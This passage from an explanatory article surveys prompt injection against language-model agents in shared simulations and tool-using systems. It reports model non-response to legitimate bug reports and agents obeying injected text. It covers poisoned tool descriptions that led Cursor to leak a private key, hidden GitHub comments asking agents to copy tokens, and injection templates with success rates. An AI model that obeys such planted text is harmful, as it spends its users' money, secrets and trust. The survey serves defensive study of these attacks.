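# Prompt injection and authorization in language-model agents that share a world state and use external tools

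## What is shared world state, and why might an agent obey text it finds there?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. On each pass, the program gives the model a description of the current situation and a list of possible actions, then carries out the action named in the model's reply. When several agents act in one simulated town, trade in one market or move robots around one warehouse, they need a common record of where things are and what has happened. This record, the shared world state, holds the objects, places, messages and events that the agents read and change. An ordinary program called the world server stores the record and applies the agents' actions to it.

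Each agent receives both the record and its instructions as text, so anyone who can write to the record, for instance by leaving a notice or sending a message, may be able to insert instructions among the facts. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a closed simulation, the worst outcome is probably a spoiled experiment. But some agents also have tools that reach real services, and an agent that can send email or pay a bill can do damage outside the simulation.

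### From blackboards to simulated towns

Shared records are decades older than language models. In a blackboard system, independent programs post partial results and hypotheses to a common workspace, where other programs can refine or refute them. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to Hearsay-II, an early speech-understanding system whose "knowledge sources" cooperated through a central store and a scheduler. The paper uses the design as a testbed for the security of language-model agents. The agents read and post on append-only boards, and a graph determines which agents belong to which board.

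Terrarium extends classical optimisation methods in which programs exchange messages that follow engineered schemas, but its agents write their entries in free-form English. A program that expects a number in a field can receive a wrong number, but it is hard to see how it could receive a new assignment. An agent that reads prose can receive a new assignment as well as a wrong number.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a town of 25 agents that all run on a model from the ChatGPT family. The town's server keeps the shared world state in a structured file that lists each agent's location, current action and the object it is using. At every time step the server checks the file for changes, moves the agents, updates the objects, and sends each agent whatever is within its visual range. When an agent makes espresso, the coffee machine's entry changes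 from "idle" to "brewing coffee", and nearby agents receive the new status.

The model works on sentences, so the software has to turn the record into them. Smallville is stored as a tree of areas and objects, and a stove listed under a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent also has a memory stream, a running list in plain English of what it has perceived. Before a decision, software scores those memories for recency, importance and relevance and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, the text the model receives. A sentence that an agent perceived in the morning can therefore reappear in its prompt that evening.

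People can also enter Smallville, even as visitors with no history there, and the residents treat them as they treat one another. To command an agent, a person speaks as its "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the sentence as a directive. The command still reaches the model as text in a prompt, with this framing in place of a separate command channel. Park and colleagues listed "prompt hacking" among the weaknesses they had not yet tested, along with "memory hacking", in which a conversation convinces an agent of an event that never happened.

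### One step of the loop

*Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) presents a small simulator. In its example run, twenty agents move on a grid that contains a café, a library and two fires. At each step, the program finds which agents are close enough to talk, prompts the model for each agent's message, delivers the messages, and then prompts the model again for each agent's move. The prompts contain numbers such as a room's occupancy, along with recent memories and received messages. The model replies in a structured format, and ordinary code moves the agent by one cell or leaves it where it is. An agent outside a fire's radius can learn about the fire only from other agents' messages.

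Agents with richer tools go through the same motions:

1. The world server selects what the agent may perceive and renders it as text.
2. The agent program joins this text to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools, the user's task and the history so far. The result is one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments on which the model computes.
3. The model extends the sequence token by token. Its output may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
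4. Other software reads the tool call and executes it. The result comes back as more text, and the next pass begins.

The model itself only produces text. An email leaves the building because a program read that text and acted on it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the joining in step 2 works. Each model has a chat template, a fixed format that places markers before and after each piece of text to show whether it came from the system, the user or a tool. These markers are all that distinguishes the developer's instructions from a stranger's notice, because the model's architecture does not keep the two separate.

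### Why the markers do not settle who is in charge

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) condenses the published rules of several model vendors into a ranking of authority. The platform's system prompt is near the top and the user's message is in the middle. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, messages from other agents and automatically saved memories are at the bottom and have no authority. Nearly everything an agent learns from a shared world state arrives through these bottom channels. If models always followed the ranking, an agent could learn from a notice it found there but would never treat it as a command.

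Engineers have separated commands from data before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the fix, a 1980s signalling standard that moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can now send the command and the text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

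David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection can't be cured the way SQL injection can. A database treats commands and data differently, and a fix for SQL injection restores that boundary. Training a language model to prefer instructions over data tries to add a boundary that the model doesn't inherently have, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

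The internals bear this out, at least at the first layer. A model begins by converting each token into a vector, its embedding, and a given word gets the same embedding in an order as in a notice. Later layers mix these vectors by attention, in which the update at one position is a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on. Splitting the sum into trusted positions $T$ and untrusted positions $U$ gives

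$$\tilde{h} = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha_j$ is the weight on that position. Nothing in the standard design holds the weights on $U$ at zero. A model that held them there could not read the notice at all.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, built a formal result on this structure. They require that decisions such as whether to call a tool stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but keeps its meaning. They then prove that a model which processes orders and data in one shared pipeline cannot guarantee this. Part of the argument is a formula for the lowest possible error when guessing, from an internal vector alone, whether the source was trusted:

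$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions of vectors are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible guess is still wrong 1% of the time.

How much this proves depends on the overlap. Raw embeddings do overlap, because orders and notices share words. Pant and colleagues assume that the deeper layers, where the decision takes shape, overlap too. A model could in principle use the markers to push trusted and untrusted text into fully separate regions, and whether real models do so has to be measured. The theorem also gives no failure rate for any particular model, and it doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool call may run.

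In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role markers determine how a model internally represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers leave. They then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined the representation, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent on average, and never put "tool" above 20 percent. This suggests that text that sounds like a user leaves much the same trace as text that carries the user's marker.

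The trace also predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make a web-reading agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The agent complied 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent when it registered most. This is fairly strong evidence that agents obey injected commands in large part because they mistake where the commands came from, though the four probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters and the largest commercial models may differ.

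A model that misreads the source of a command does not always obey it. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues found that a plain fake user command on a web page succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts against every model but one, against which it succeeded in 26 percent. They attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks from training, which would explain why it fails when the attack is new.

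*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models trained to distinguish system from user roles also rely on shortcuts besides the markers, such as the type of task in the text and how close the text is to the start of the sequence. A model can therefore appear to distinguish roles correctly on tests where the shortcut matches the true role.

Developers can build some of the missing distinction into the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle, so that a word has one vector as an order and another as data. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without attack examples. The rotated models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than models with only markers and an explanatory prompt on a test of whether a model executes stray commands in the instructions and ignores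 them in the data. On one injection benchmark, the average attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal) fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent, so the shared embedding is part of the cause but not all of it.

### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first most people pictured the user as the attacker. In this form, called direct prompt injection, a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot reveal its system prompt. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which someone tries to extract content that the model's safety training forbids. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by mechanism, since injection, unlike jailbreaking, requires a trusted instruction to override.

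Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model will later retrieve as data. The attacker doesn't access the victim's system directly and need not know who the victim is. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. When a user opened the chat beside a web page, text on the page that was invisible to human readers influenced the model. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and that handling an untrusted page becomes comparable to running a stranger's code.

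Who is harmed depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. A direct attacker starts with whatever access the application gives its users. An indirect attacker may start with none and use the victim's, a pattern known in computer security as the confused deputy. Indirect injection is the natural form in a shared world state, because agents learn what is going on by reading what others have written.

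### Three terms from access control

Authentication establishes who is making a request. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, a US government technical guideline, says it shows that "a given claimant is a subscriber who has been previously authenticated". Authorization determines what that party may do. A credential is a key, token or password that gives access to a service.

All three predate language models, and adapting them to agents is unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asked industry how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action. It also asked how to grant an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

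### A town with twelve agents

In an invented example, twelve agents live in a small town, each with a name, a job and a daily routine. One database holds the town's whole state: where each agent is, what each has said, and what is posted on the public notice board. The world server reads and writes that database, and before each agent's turn it converts the relevant part into text.

Every agent has five tools. Three act on the simulation, and two are live, meaning that they reach services outside it.

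| Tool | Reach | What a call does |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Simulation | Changes the agent's location in the database |
| Speak | Simulation | Stores a message that nearby agents will read |
| Read notices | Simulation | Returns the text of the notices on the board |
| Send email | Live | Sends a real message to a real address |
| Pay | Live | Transfers real money |

The live tools are for ordinary work, such as ordering flour by email and paying the supplier, as the baker does. But the town's designers gave all twelve agents the same five tools, so the gardener can also make payments, even if the job never requires it. The mail and payment services each require a credential.

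Outside visitors may post notices on the board in their own words, and the world server stores this text in the same database as everything else. When an agent calls the tool for reading notices, the visitors' text comes back as a tool result and enters the agent's prompt, in the same sequence as the system prompt and the task.

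## Through which channels can an attacker's text reach an agent?

The notice board is only one way into an agent's prompt. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a field in the record as an attack point if it holds free-form text, some operation writes to it, and some operation shows it to the agent. A timestamp doesn't qualify because it can't hold free-form text. The body of an email does, and the name of a shop may too.

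In the invented town, the channels differ in who can write to them, when an agent reads them and how long the text lasts:

| Channel | Who can write | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object name or description | Whoever creates or edits the object | Each time the object is in range | Until someone edits the object |
| Sign in a camera image | Anyone who can put a sign in view | While the sign is in the frame | Until someone takes it down |
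| Message | Any agent or visitor who may speak or post | On delivery | As long as the history or memory keeps it |
| Profile | The person or agent it describes | When a search or introduction returns it | Until its owner changes it |
| Stored memory | The agent's own software, copying what the agent perceived | Whenever the software retrieves the entry | Possibly the whole simulation |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write to the tool's source | Right after the call | The rest of the session, and longer at the source |
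| Tool description | The tool's provider | Before any call, along with the task | As long as the tool stays connected |

### Objects, signs and memories

The world server writes object names into the sentences that agents read, which is easy to overlook because the names look like labels. If visitors may name a market stall, whatever they type becomes part of the description of the square that an agent reads. A limit of twenty characters closes most of this channel. Object descriptions need more room to be useful, so a length limit is less effective there.

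Some agents give their model images from a real or simulated camera. An attacker can then reach the model by placing a sign in view, and the sign's words never pass through a text field that the world server could check. The attacker needs access to the place but not an account. This channel probably matters most for robots in buildings open to the public.

An attacker can write to an agent's memory without breaking into it, because software like Smallville's saves whatever the agent perceives. If the baker reads a notice on Monday, the software can retrieve it from memory on Thursday, even if someone has since taken it down. If agents share a memory, the same entry can reach all of them.

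### Messages between agents on GitHub

The code-hosting site GitHub is a real-world example of the message channel. Many projects there run agents that sort bug reports or review proposed changes, and these agents read text that anyone with an account can post. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to agents, and confirmed that 2,281 of them contained hidden text meant for AI systems.

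Two thirds of these items came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, a worker agent claims a task by posting a hidden marker in its thread, waits eight seconds and re-reads the thread, and the earliest claim wins. The thread serves as a shared world state, and anyone who can comment can post the same marker. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in ten projects that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. An attacker would gain most from forging these. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a project's real markers, and they did not check whether the software that reads the markers verifies who posted them.

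### Profiles in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested the profile channel in a market simulation built at Microsoft. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent sells for each business. The agents deal with each other through a central server that offers five actions: search, send a message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. Each business registers a name and a description, and search returns both, so an assistant reads text written by a business before contacting anyone.

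The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, all synthetic. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase earned the customer a utility of

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is twice the average price of the items wanted. An assistant that pays the wrong business loses the whole price.

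When descriptions were honest and the server returned the three best-matching businesses, assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. When a search returned a hundred results instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Assistants also took the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

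For the manipulation tests, Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five dishonest ones:

- **Authority:** invented awards and certificates.
- **Social proof:** invented reviews and customer numbers.
- **Loss aversion:** warnings about food poisoning at nearby competitors.
- **Basic injection:** a fake end to the description, followed by a supposed system instruction to choose this business.
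- **Strong injection:** a fake emergency alert that names competitors as closed or under investigation and forbids contact with them.

They measured the mean number of payments that the manipulated business received, out of a possible three.

| Assistant's model | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none, under any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Small; payments typically stayed below 1 |
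| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small, except under strong injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Large; injection often captured every payment, and persuasion also raised payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large; invented credentials and reviews worked especially well |
| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because the model rarely managed to pay anyone |

The paper reports a mean of 1.6 for Gemini's exception. It describes this as both a drop and a sign of vulnerability, so it is unclear whether the payments rose or fell.

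The strong injection combines a command with false news about competitors, so its effect can't be attributed to the command alone. Invented awards and reviews contain no command, but they still led the weaker models to make payments. All of these models are more than a year old, and the resistance of the best ones was tested with fixed texts that nobody had tuned to defeat them.

### Tool results

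A tool result arrives in the middle of a task, when the agent has just requested information and is about to use it. Anyone who can write to the source the tool reads, such as an inbox, a web page or a bug tracker, can put text in the result.

In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. Nakibly and Babo found a comment in the report's raw text that was hidden from the maintainers but reached the project's duplicate-finding agent. The comment addressed the agent by name, described a made-up maintenance mode, and told the agent to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might print it.

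Most earlier test suites planted the attacker's text in places that researchers had picked by hand. In ToolHazard, language models build the test environments and find the places where text could be planted. A model reads sample tasks, infers what kind of system they belong to (hospital billing, for instance), and writes a working program with records, rules and tools. One agent then tries the tools while another checks the results, and environments with low scores are dropped.

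To find attack points, a model reads the program's code and matches each free-text field with the tools that write to it and the tools that read from it. The software then records an agent doing the task on clean data and keeps only the fields the agent read. Finally, an attacker agent writes an unwanted task, wraps it in one of six templates, and appends it to a field through an ordinary write tool.

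The resulting benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments, and a task takes about 16 steps on average. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the environment and scores each attack by the share of its conditions that hold. The success rates can therefore include partly completed attacks. The table shows them for three of the seven models, in percent:

| Template | How it works | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
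|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | Declares the task finished and cancels earlier instructions | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Important template | Poses as a message from the user that asks for another job first | 51 | 23 | 73 |
| Multi-turn | Adds a forged conversation in which the agent has already agreed | 33 | 24 | 73 |
| Decision hijacking | Redefines success so that the task fails without the extra job | 45 | 36 | 75 |
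| Reasoning criteria | Presents the job as a requirement that the record does not yet meet | 45 | 63 | 40 |
| Tool selection | Poses as the user and supplies a ready-made tool call | 59 | 33 | 73 |

The best-known template hardly works any more, which fits the earlier finding that models recognise familiar attacks. Mou and colleagues conclude that newer models are also somewhat safer in general. But in their results, attacks using the reasoning-criteria template succeeded more often against newer models. The rate rose from 30 percent for GPT-4.1 to 45 percent for GPT-5, and from 33 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 63 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This template resembles a rule that belongs to the data and never tells the model to ignore anything, so a model that is more careful about rules may be more likely to follow it.

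The text's position and format also matter. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered the text early in the task, and when the text was in the last field of a tool's response. They also succeeded more often in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON. This is a problem for simulated towns, where the world server turns structured records into sentences.

ToolHazard also generates training data. Mou and colleagues trained two small models, first on successful runs in clean environments and then by reinforcement learning in poisoned ones. The reward was

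$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}}$$

so a model that refused to do anything earned nothing. For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on ToolHazard's own benchmark fell from 36 to 18 percent, while the completion rate for legitimate tasks rose from 68 to 76. Most of that gain did not depend on the attack examples, because training in clean environments alone brought the rate down to 19 percent. The examples mattered more on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers had built. There the rate fell from 29 to 18 percent, compared with 27 after clean training.

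These environments are synthetic, and the paper presents them as a stress test and not as an estimate of risk in deployed systems.

### Tool descriptions

A tool's provider supplies a description of what the tool does, and the agent program places it in the prompt next to the task so that the model can use the tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets a user connect an agent to tool servers run by different parties.

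Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a dishonest provider can attack an agent through a tool's description. The firm wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. In the description, it instructed the model to first read a configuration file and a private key from the user's computer and pass their contents in an extra argument, which the agent did. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog left out most of the argument, including the key.

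In another experiment, the firm connected two servers, a legitimate one that sent email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description included a false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the email to the attacker. The malicious tool never had to run, because its description was already in the prompt when the agent used the email tool. In the invented town, a malicious description of the notice-reading tool could change how the baker makes payments.

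A provider can also change the description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and recommended that clients show users the full description, compare it with a stored checksum, and control the flow of data between servers. The firm, which sells agent security, demonstrated these attacks on one product and did not report success rates.

Ten days later the firm released a scanner that looks for poisoned and altered tool descriptions (Invariant Labs, *Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). The protocol already had annotations that let a server declare that a tool only reads data, can destroy data, or reaches outside its local environment. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counted five proposals made since then for further annotations, and one about trust and sensitivity was still a draft on the Model Context Protocol site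 in spring 2026. Each server writes its own annotations, so a malicious server can supply false ones.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, summarised in its *Key Changes* (2026), no longer lets a server's list of tools vary from one connection to another. This should make it harder to show an inspector one list and a victim another, at least for servers that follow the standard. A provider can still change the list for everyone. The November 2025 specification, as quoted in gkanellopoulos's *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, already told developers to distrust descriptions from untrusted servers and stated that the protocol cannot enforce this. Most of the protection still depends on the client software.

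### What people have planted in live content

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly in a crawl from October 2025, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. That is fewer than ten pages per million addresses, though they searched for known phrases and so will have missed injections with unusual wording or in other languages. About 78 percent of the injections were in the site's own content, so site owners seem to have written most of them. The most common aim was to make AI systems produce garbage (8,469 cases), followed by protecting content from reuse (4,093) and exposing bots (3,096). Only 13 injections were meant to extract data.

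About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of these injections. The models followed the injected text in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1 percent when they received it as HTML. The HTML rate was probably lower because the markup shows that the text was hidden. Small models reached 8 percent on plain text. The models had no tools, so the test measured how often they were distracted, not what damage an agent would do.

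Malicious injections on the public web may be increasing. Google scanned several versions of the same public web archive and found 32 percent more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were crude and many looked like experiments or pranks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's own test, 4 of 26 models paid. The report gives no count of real victims.

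Hidden text is far more common where the writer has something to gain from a particular reader. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company and found hidden injections in about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of the injected texts contained only data, such as lists of skills in white type, and no instructions to the model. If "injection" means only hidden instructions, the rate is closer to one résumé in a thousand.

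The clearest evidence of attacks on agents with tools comes from GitHub. Of the 2,281 hidden items, Nakibly and Babo judged 43 to be attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items scanned. They reviewed each candidate by hand and confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a model had labelled as attacks. The study covers only hidden text, so attacks in visible text would add to the total.

The attacks are rare, but more than half of the 43 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's configuration. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, sixteen to make the agent do an unrelated task, and eight to forge its verdict. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 were still online and intact, some of them in bug reports that the maintainers had closed, because closing a report does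 not remove its text.

They also replayed all 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools, running each attack once per model. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied in eight runs. It is the kind of small, fast model a project might run on every new bug report. One of the other four, Claude Opus 5.5, returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so the legitimate bug report in those runs went unsorted.

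## Can an agent be steered without any instruction?

Suppose a visitor to the invented town posts a notice that the flour supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The notice contains no command, but if the baker believes it, the next payment for flour goes to the visitor. In instruction-free manipulation, someone steers an agent by changing facts or how they are presented, and the agent causes the harm while doing its own job.

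A defence that looks for commands in data can't detect an attack that uses only false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) gives the example of DataSentinel, a detector that plants an instruction and raises an alarm when incoming text overrides it. A false claim doesn't override the instruction, so it raises no alarm. Training a model to treat notices as data doesn't help either, because a model that relies on a notice for information is already treating it as data.

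In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two of Meta's injection classifiers on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed in one email that the assistant already had authorisation to act and made an ordinary request in the other. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on such clauses could probably spot them, but it still couldn't tell a true claim of authorisation from a false one.

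Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had a language model rewrite emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message that its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a made-up earlier message from the user. These emails did contain requests, but a false fact made the requests look legitimate.

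### How much a search for commands misses

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) compares commands with false claims that aim at the same harm. It uses 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains a software project or settles disputes in a marketplace. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence is designed to raise the refund to $1,074.99, and each version targets a different belief.

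The table shows attack success rates, in percent, averaged over five models. The defence is a language model that looks for injected text in tool results and deletes it.

| Belief under attack | Planted text in the refund case | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Decision rule | Cites a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2 | 5.4 |
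| Consequences | Warns of a chargeback if the refund is smaller | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| Available actions | Claims that the system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| Meaning of an observation | Claims that the displayed sum leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Current state | Gives the larger sum as the authorised total | 18.6 | 12.1 |

Without a defence, a false statement about the current state works only slightly better than a plain request. The difference grows when the defence is in place. On two of the models, the defence fully removed 78 to 85 percent of the attacks on the objective, but only 26 to 34 percent of the attacks on observations and state.

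These rates may be lower than they would be in real work, because real users rarely write requests as carefully as the ones tested. In every case, the user's request determined the right answer or named the record or procedure that settles it. When the two closely studied models openly resisted an attack, they cited that request, record or procedure about 99 percent of the time.

Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated news succeeded in 62 percent of attempts against a simulated trading agent, compared with 14 percent for "control-plane" payloads, which target the agent's instructions rather than its beliefs about the market. By contrast, *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test in which planted comments stating that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. The results may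 differ because a reviewer can read the code itself, while a trading agent usually has no way to check the news.

### False records in a robot's world

The false claims so far reached the agent in prose, such as an email or a news item. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, put them in the description of the world itself, an attack they call environment state-text injection. They studied simulated robots and household agents in which a language model makes the plan and ordinary software carries it out. At step $t$ the model receives the user's instruction and a text version of the state

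$$S_t = \langle O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t \rangle$$

Here $O_t$ lists objects and their attributes, and $R_t$ lists relations, such as which shelf a cup is on. $Q_t$ holds affordances (what the agent can do with each object) and rules about the order of steps. $F_t$ is feedback from earlier actions.

The attacker chooses a goal in advance, such as making the agent fetch a different object, and may change only existing entries relevant to that goal. The altered text must keep its original format and mention only objects and actions that exist. The attacker can't change the user's instruction, the system prompt, the model or the software that executes the plan, and can't move anything in the world. If a book is on the desk, the attacker can change its recorded location to a shelf, but the book stays on the desk.

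An attack succeeds in planning if the model adopts the attacker's goal in its plan. It succeeds in execution if that goal has been achieved in the environment at the end. Liu and colleagues measured both success rates, as percentages, in three environments: ProgPrompt, where the model writes household plans as programs; VoxPoser, where it guides a robot arm; and AI2-THOR, a set of simulated rooms with objects to pick up and use. For comparison, they also wrote the same goals as commands and inserted them at the same point.

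| Model and environment | False state, planning | False state, execution | Command, planning | Command, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ProgPrompt | 100.00 | 47.06 | 66.18 | 32.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, VoxPoser | 97.37 | 42.11 | 86.84 | 34.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AI2-THOR | 100.00 | 48.08 | 88.46 | 37.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average** | 99.12 | 45.75 | 80.49 | 34.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ProgPrompt | 98.18 | 63.64 | 50.91 | 20.00 |
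| GPT-5.6 Luna, VoxPoser | 91.38 | 41.38 | 81.03 | 25.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AI2-THOR | 47.62 | 34.29 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna, average** | 79.06 | 46.44 | 46.20 | 17.51 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed commands so often that false state could hardly steer it more often, so GPT-5.6 Luna is more informative. In AI2-THOR, Luna almost never adopted a goal given as a command, but it adopted the same goal nearly half the time when it was given as a fact. In the same environment, Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted the goal 5.83 percent of the time when it was given as a command and 100 percent of the time when it was given as a fact. Resistance to commands therefore seems to offer little protection against false facts.

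Execution rates are lower than planning rates because a plan has to work in the real state of the environment, which the attacker hasn't changed. The agent may be unable to reach the substitute object, the plan may skip a necessary step such as opening a door, or the software may have no action that matches what the model wrote. The three models' average execution rates differ by at most about two points, while their planning rates differ by as much as twenty. This suggests that the limit on execution comes mostly from the environments. Making a payment has fewer preconditions than grasping an object, so the gap between planning and execution would probably be much smaller for a live tool.

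The false entries also have to be in the right kinds of fields and agree with one another. When Liu and colleagues stopped matching each false fact to the kind of field where it belongs, the planning rate fell from 100 to 12.5 percent. When they let the altered entries contradict one another, it fell to 37.5 percent. An attacker who can write to only one field may therefore succeed much less often than the table suggests.

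The study assumes that the state has already been corrupted, whether through faulty perception, a bad map or a tampered cache. It measures the effects of that corruption, not how hard it is to achieve, and it tests no defence. The rates cover only the tasks that the agent completed when nobody interfered. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in VoxPoser, this was a quarter of the tasks, so those rates are based on few cases. In a demonstration on a real humanoid robot, altered state text made the robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. However, the researchers had typed in the state by hand because the robot's cameras did not feed the planner.

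### One gloomy sentence in a market

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, left the state of the world alone and changed how an agent's market data looked. In their simulation, two or three firms sell similar products, and a language-model agent sets each firm's price in each of 300 rounds. The agent sees the prices and its own profits from the last five rounds. It also knows its cost, $1.00 per unit, and the exact formula for the demand $q_i$ that firm $i$ will face:

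$$q_i = \frac{\exp((a_i - p_i)/\mu)}{1 + \sum_j \exp((a_j - p_j)/\mu)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product (2 for every firm), and $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

With two firms, competition should lead to a price of about $1.47, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone. Two firms that maximised their joint profit would charge about $1.92. The profit index compares the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds, $\bar{\pi}$, with the profits at these two prices:

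$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{NE}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{NE}}$$

An index of 0 matches competition and 1 matches monopoly. At about −1.95 the two firms make no profit on average, and below that they sell at a loss.

The attacker is a rival firm that can edit the market information in the target's prompt, perhaps through a company that supplies price data. Lee and Park tested edits of three kinds:

- **Format:** a price of 1.47 becomes 147 cents, or a phrase in words.
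- **Order:** the firms appear in a different sequence.
- **Comment:** a short remark about the market appears above the price history, with no numbers and no advice.

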